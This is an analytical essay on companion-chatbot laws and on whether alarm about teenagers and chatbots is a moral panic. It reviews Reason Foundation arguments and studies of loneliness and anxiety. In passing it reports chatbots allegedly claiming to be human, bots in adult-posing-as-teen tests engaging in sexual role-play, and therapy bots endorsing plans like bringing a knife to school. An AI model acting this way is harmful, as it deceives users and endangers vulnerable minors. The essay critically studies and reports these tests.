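The new text also lets companies use age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system, so users wouldn't always have to hand an identity card to a new firm. Companies must collect as little data as possible, delete it when they no longer need it, and not share it. Neither version creates a central database, although the Reason Foundation claims that the bill "builds a national identity database of every chatbot user". The Foundation is right that rules about storing data don't prevent every leak. Senator Alex Padilla of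 California voted for the bill but also worried about privacy, and suggested that the age checks might need to be "fine-tuned".

### Chilled and compelled speech

The fourth objection is about what chatbots may and must say. The old text made it a crime to offer a chatbot while recklessly disregarding a "risk" that it would encourage minors to "describe" sexual conduct. Brown feared that, to be safe, companies would shut down conversations about contraception or sexual orientation for adults as well as minors. The committee seems to have taken this seriously. The offense now covers a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or "erotically" describes or simulates it for them, so it doesn't cover a plain answer about condoms. Cautious companies might still overreact, because the bill lacks the safe harbor that the Foundation's backgrounder asks for, which would protect companies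 that test their products and fix problems.

The committee also dropped the reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human, but kept the one at the start of each conversation. That notice is hard to object to, since it is true and the bots in the Garcia case allegedly claimed to be human.

Brown has a better case against the notice about professional services, which the new text keeps. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to say at the start of each conversation and regularly afterward that it "does not provide medical, legal, financial, or psychological services", even if the user only asked for a pancake recipe. The bill still forbids a chatbot from representing "indirectly" that it is a licensed professional, and Brown worries that officials could apply this to any confident answer about tax or medicine.

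### A 15-year-old and her Spanish tutor

Suppose a 15-year-old girl in California practices Spanish with a bot called Lucía, which has a cheerful personality and an invented life in Seville. The bot remembers earlier lessons and might start the next one by asking whether the girl is still upset with her sister.

Lucía is almost certainly a companion chatbot under SB 243, because the law doesn't exempt tutoring. The girl can keep using it, but the company needs a self-harm protocol. If the company knows her age, it must also remind her to take a break every three hours, though few Spanish lessons last that long.

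AB 1064 as passed would have covered Lucía too, because the bot remembers the girl, asks unprompted questions about her feelings and talks with her about her life. The company would have had to make sure that Lucía couldn't foreseeably do anything the bill prohibited, which might include praising the girl's bad grammar to keep her happy. Or it could have stopped Lucía from asking about the sister, which would have made the tutor slightly duller but meant that the bill no longer applied.

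Under the GUARD Act she would lose access to Lucía, even if her parents approved. The old text would have covered the bot because conversation practice is a simulated interpersonal interaction. The new text covers it because Lucía is a lasting character that simulates a continuing relationship. The exemption for narrow bots wouldn't help, since a tutor that can't change the subject would be of little use for conversation practice. Cato's analysts warned that the bill could stop young people from practicing a foreign language with a chatbot. They were right about tutors like Lucía, but a tutor with no persona or memory would probably stay legal under the new text, as long as it didn't become a confidant.

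### Rules the Foundation would accept

Reason Foundation's comments to state legislatures are more accommodating than its papers on Congress. In *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (February 2026), the Foundation objected to the state bill's rules against "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise", because companies and courts would have to argue about tone. But it spoke well of two requirements that a company can test: telling users that the bot isn't human and having a protocol for suicidal users.

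The Foundation also proposed an affirmative defense, which would let a company defeat most claims under the law by proving that it had disclosed that the bot is an AI, kept it from claiming to be human, and referred suicidal users to crisis services. These steps resemble the core requirements of California's SB 243, so the Foundation could probably accept much of that law, though it might want a clearer rule on when a company "knows" that a user is a minor. It complained that the Washington bill was vague on this point, which would encourage companies to collect too much data.

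In March 2026 the Foundation opposed a California bill to ban toys containing companion chatbots until 2031. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) points out that the ban would treat a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as one with no safeguards, so manufacturers would have no reason to compete on safety. The Foundation preferred the usual method of toy regulation, in which the state identifies particular hazards and sets standards for them. This is a sensible objection to a ban, but the Foundation didn't suggest any standards to replace it.

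### Twelve states and a new California law

Twelve states had passed companion-bot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington will take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the bot is an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users, the two rules the Foundation praised.

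The laws differ on nearly everything else. Five cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", while most of the others apply only where there is something like a continuing relationship. Colorado and Georgia make companies estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexual content. Connecticut has adopted a test much like the one Newsom rejected. It forbids offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A startup with users in all twelve states will need legal advice to follow these different rules, which supports the Foundation's case for a single national standard. The GUARD Act wouldn't provide one, because it would let states keep any rule at least as protective as its own.

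Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on a new bill, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to have safety plans and to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Companies that fail to act could face liability. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the law and said it preserved "continued access to useful AI tools". The company's support makes it harder to argue that the industry can't cope with rules of this kind, though it doesn't prove that the law is good.

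No one appears to have challenged a companion-bot law in court yet. The nearest cases concern social media. The trade group NetChoice is suing New York over a law that will make platforms display mental health warnings, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. It argues that the state is forcing companies to speak its "preferred message". A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, and NetChoice has brought the same kind of case in California. If NetChoice wins, the GUARD Act's notice about professional services would look vulnerable to a legal challenge. A notice that a chatbot is not human would be easier to defend, because American courts are generally more tolerant of rules that make companies state plain facts about their products.

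## Is the alarm about teenagers and chatbots a moral panic?

Reason's writers oppose the companion-bot laws partly because they think the fear behind them is exaggerated. In October 2025, Brown wrote that Senator Hawley "never met a new tech panic he couldn't embrace". People often use the word "panic" just to dismiss a worry, but sociologists have given the idea a fairly exact meaning.

### What makes alarm a panic

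The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. Cohen studied scuffles between two British youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at seaside towns in 1964. The damage was modest, but newspapers described something close to a riot, magistrates imposed harsh sentences, and much of the public came to see these young people as a threat to society.

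The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later listed five signs of a moral panic: concern, hostility toward the supposed culprits, wide agreement that the threat is real, disproportion, and volatility (the alarm flares up and dies down quickly). Disproportion matters most, because the other signs could accompany a sensible reaction.

A moral panic can grow out of true events, since some mods and rockers really did break windows. The alarm about chatbots could therefore be a panic even if a chatbot contributed to Sewell Setzer's death. Judging whether it is one requires comparing the alarm with the size of the threat, which is hard while the technology is new. In the 1950s, Americans worried that crime comics were turning children into delinquents, and the Senate held hearings that look rather silly now. In the same decade, doctors correctly warned that cigarettes caused lung cancer.

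### Brown and the sex robots

Brown first wrote about a version of this subject in 2015, in a Reason feature about sex robots, which were then worrying journalists and social media users. Brown recalled in 2025 that its gist was "basically calm down," because the robots didn't exist, wouldn't for some time, and would do little damage if they ever arrived. By then chatbots could provide romance and dirty talk without a body, and Brown thought the advice still held.

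The argument depends on Brown's claim that most people want to believe a partner shares their desire. Brown says this is why the most successful webcam performers tend to be those who seem most "real". Only "a small minority", on this view, will find a chatbot as good as a human partner, mostly people who can't sustain a relationship or don't want one. If a bot eases their loneliness, Brown writes, "we should just let them be". Brown expects that for other adults, talking dirty to a chatbot will be like calling a phone sex line.

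This is a plausible guess about adults, and nobody has the long-run data to test it. But Brown herself writes that people want "at least an illusion of mutuality", and companion apps are getting better at producing that illusion. A bot that remembers last week's fight and asks how it ended is much more convincing than a phone sex line, so better software could make the minority larger. The argument also fits teenagers badly, because a 14-year-old has had little chance to find out whether he can sustain a relationship.

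Brown came of age in the era of AOL chatrooms and, from that experience, sees a little sexually explicit chatting by teenagers as nothing new. Brown considers a bot safer than classmates or strangers on the internet, since strangers may be predators or extortionists. That is a fair point about one kind of danger, but the comparison leaves out that a bot is available all night, unlike a person in a chatroom.

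Brown briefly concedes that chatbots shouldn't be designed to get sexually explicit with under-18s, which is an important concession. If such bots are bad products, then at least some of the alarm is justified, and the remaining disagreement is over whether a federal criminal law is the right response.

### The studies behind the "lifeline"

Reason made a stronger claim in September 2025, warning in a headline that restricting chatbots "Could Cut Off a Mental Health Lifeline". The article quoted policy analyst Alex Ambrose, who complained that federal regulators had asked companies only about the harms of chatbots, not their benefits. Reason then cited two studies of those benefits.

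*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2025) reports a trial of a chatbot called Friend. Researchers randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in active war zones either to use Friend every day or to have an hour of conventional psychotherapy three times a week. Anxiety on the Hamilton scale, a standard clinical rating, fell by 30% with the chatbot and 45% with therapy. On the Beck Anxiety Inventory, it fell by 35% with the chatbot and 50% with therapy.

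Reason reported all four numbers correctly, though it called the second scale the Beck Depression Inventory, which is a different test. The bigger problem is that the trial had no untreated group. People often enter a trial when they feel at their worst and improve somewhat anyway, so part of the 30% may not be due to the chatbot. The comparison does establish that therapy worked better. The abstract calls the participants women but doesn't give their ages.

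It is unclear how much Friend resembles a companion bot. *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* describes a Ukrainian self-help chatbot, also called Friend, that uses a decision tree rather than AI and offers exercises for coping with acute stress. The trial calls its Friend AI-powered, so it may have used another version. Either way, the women used it for psychological support during a war, which is very different from an American teenager's role-play with a *Game of Thrones* character.

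The loneliness research is better evidence. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the *Journal of Consumer Research* article that Reason cited, reports several experiments with a companion bot called Jessie. In one, people spent 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the bot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier.

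Reason quoted the finding that the bot was "on par only with interacting with another person". That person was a stranger whom the software had paired with the participant for a paid online study, not a friend, so the finding is less impressive than it sounds. Both effects were also small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

De Freitas and colleagues then had 314 people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. The chats lowered loneliness every day, by about six points on average. But the gap between the two groups didn't widen over the week, so the relief didn't seem to build up. Erik Hermann, a marketing scholar whom Schoenberger quoted in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, praised the paper as the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". A week of short daily chats can't show what happens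 to someone who talks to a bot for hours a day over many months, as Setzer allegedly did.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues compared Jessie with a formal assistant that ran on the same language model but showed no emotion. Loneliness fell by almost nine points with Jessie and by only two with the assistant, and the researchers concluded that feeling heard explained much of the benefit. This supports Reason's position, because a bill that left teenagers with only the unemotional version would take away most of the comfort. It should also worry Reason, because feeling heard is presumably what makes some users dependent.

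The participants in these experiments were about 40 years old on average, so neither study Reason cited supports a claim about teenagers, and Reason's suggestion that restrictions could "put more children at risk" was speculation.

There is somewhat better evidence for that side. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pools randomized trials among people aged 15 to 39. In the 18 trials that measured anxiety, it fell by about 0.37 of a standard deviation more in the chatbot groups than in the control groups. Results varied widely from trial to trial, and the age range includes far more adults than schoolchildren. Anat Shoshani, a psychologist in Israel, found that a chatbot named Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, but told HCPLive that the result should be read cautiously, partly because the trial took place during a long period of national stress.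 Shoshani's registered plan for a Kai trial, listed by ISRCTN as *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, specifies university students with mild to moderate distress. These results make it plausible that a well-designed support tool could help a 16-year-old, but they are much weaker evidence that a bot playing a girlfriend could.

### What goes wrong in testing

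The most vivid evidence of harm comes from tests in which adults posed as teenagers. In 2025 Common Sense Media, working with a Stanford psychiatry lab, tested Character.AI, Replika and Nomi this way. The bots readily took part in sexual role-play and sometimes gave dangerous advice, and Common Sense concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* reports a more systematic test. A researcher posed as a troubled teenager with ten bots acting as therapists. Two were companion bots, two were general assistants, and the rest were therapy characters on a role-playing service or products sold as therapeutic support. The researcher asked each bot to approve of six bad ideas, including bringing a knife to school, dating an adult and staying in a bedroom for a month. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and none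 opposed all six.

Tests like these show what a bot will do when someone pushes it, but not how often real teenagers do so or what happens to them afterward. Companies have also changed some of the products since. Still, a human counselor who approved of a third of such plans would be fired, even without data on how many teenagers had been harmed.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Long-term evidence is thinner. In a 2025 trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and on personal or impersonal topics, for four weeks. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how much time to spend, so the trial couldn't show that the extra time caused the loneliness.

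The same difficulty affects the largest survey of young people. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

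Gallup measured both at the same time, so it can't tell which came first. Loneliness may lead teenagers to chatbots, chatbots may take up evenings they would have spent with friends, or something else may cause both. One candidate is the lack of a trusted adult outside the family, which Gallup found was strongly associated with having no close friendships of any kind. The researchers warned that their findings couldn't separate these explanations. Doing so would require following the same teenagers for a year or two, or randomly varying their access to chatbots.

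The Gallup result doesn't contradict the Jessie experiments. A lonely boy could feel better after every chat and still grow lonelier over several months if the chats replaced trying to make friends.

Other figures in the survey are reassuring. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries young people gave their AI companionship a middling rating, as Gault notes. These findings are hard to reconcile with claims that a generation is giving up on human beings, and so far they fit Brown's prediction fairly well.

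### How common is serious harm?

The deaths that started the debate are real, and so are the conversations, but no jury has decided whether a chatbot caused either death. Nobody knows how many teenagers have been seriously harmed by chatbots. In a 2023 federal survey, about one in five American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Since most teenagers now use chatbots, many who are suicidal will have told one about it, and investigators will find chat logs after many deaths whether or not the chatbot contributed.

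OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on these people, which may have been helpful for some and harmful for others.

Commentators at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have argued that AI companions call for public health regulation. This approach is attractive because it takes small risks seriously when very many people face them. If chatbots seriously harmed only one in 10,000 of their roughly 13 million American users aged 13 to 17, that would still be about 1,300 children. That rate is hypothetical, but it shows how a harm could be too rare for most families to see and still justify a law. The same arithmetic applies to benefits, so a regulator who used it would also have to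 count the teenagers whom chatbots had comforted.

### Would restriction help?

Even if the harm were common, taking chatbots away from teenagers might not reduce it. They could lie about their age, move to a general assistant that isn't built for emotional conversations, or keep their troubles to themselves.

The closest thing to a direct test is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI. Some participants said they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to the chatbot.

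This is awkward for Reason because random assignment addresses the problem with the Gallup survey. But the effect was small, and 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. Zhao and colleagues studied people who had agreed to stop using every AI assistant, whereas a ban on companion bots would still let teenagers do their homework with ChatGPT. If anything, the experiment suggests that the loss of human contact comes partly from ordinary, useful chatbots that most of the bills would not restrict.

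No comparable experiment seems to exist for minors or for heavy users of companion bots. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 would have been a good opportunity to run one, since many teenagers lost their companions at about the same time. Researchers could have asked whether those teenagers slept more, saw their friends more or simply moved to another app.

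### Where the charge holds

It is fair to call the most sweeping claims panic. Brown reported that Hawley posted "AI chatbots are literally killing kids", treating disputed causes as settled and not mentioning how rare such deaths may be. An Ohio legislator introduced a bill to stop people from marrying chatbots, though no government was proposing to allow it. Nor has anyone produced enough evidence that the typical companion bot does harm to justify banning all of them for minors.

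The charge of moral panic is much weaker against complaints about particular behavior. A company can test whether its bot will engage in sexual role-play with a 13-year-old or approve of a plan to bring a knife to school. If it will, the company should fix it, even if nobody knows the national rate of harm. Brown accepts this for sexual content, and it's hard to see why suicide should be different.

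Critics of the industry reply that people also defended social media by comparing it to comics and television, and that a generation of children grew up using it while researchers argued. This reply has some merit, because waiting for good evidence is also a choice, and children would be harmed if it turned out to be the wrong one.

But it assumes that the alarm over social media was justified, which is still disputed. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the best-known critic of social media, published "Seven Lines of Evidence Against Social Media" in the spring of 2026, after verdicts against Meta in lawsuits over addiction. Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026) mocked it as a victory lap and cited a new Pew study as proof that another moral panic had collapsed. Both sides in the chatbot debate can therefore cite social media as a warning, one against acting too late and the other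 against acting on fear.
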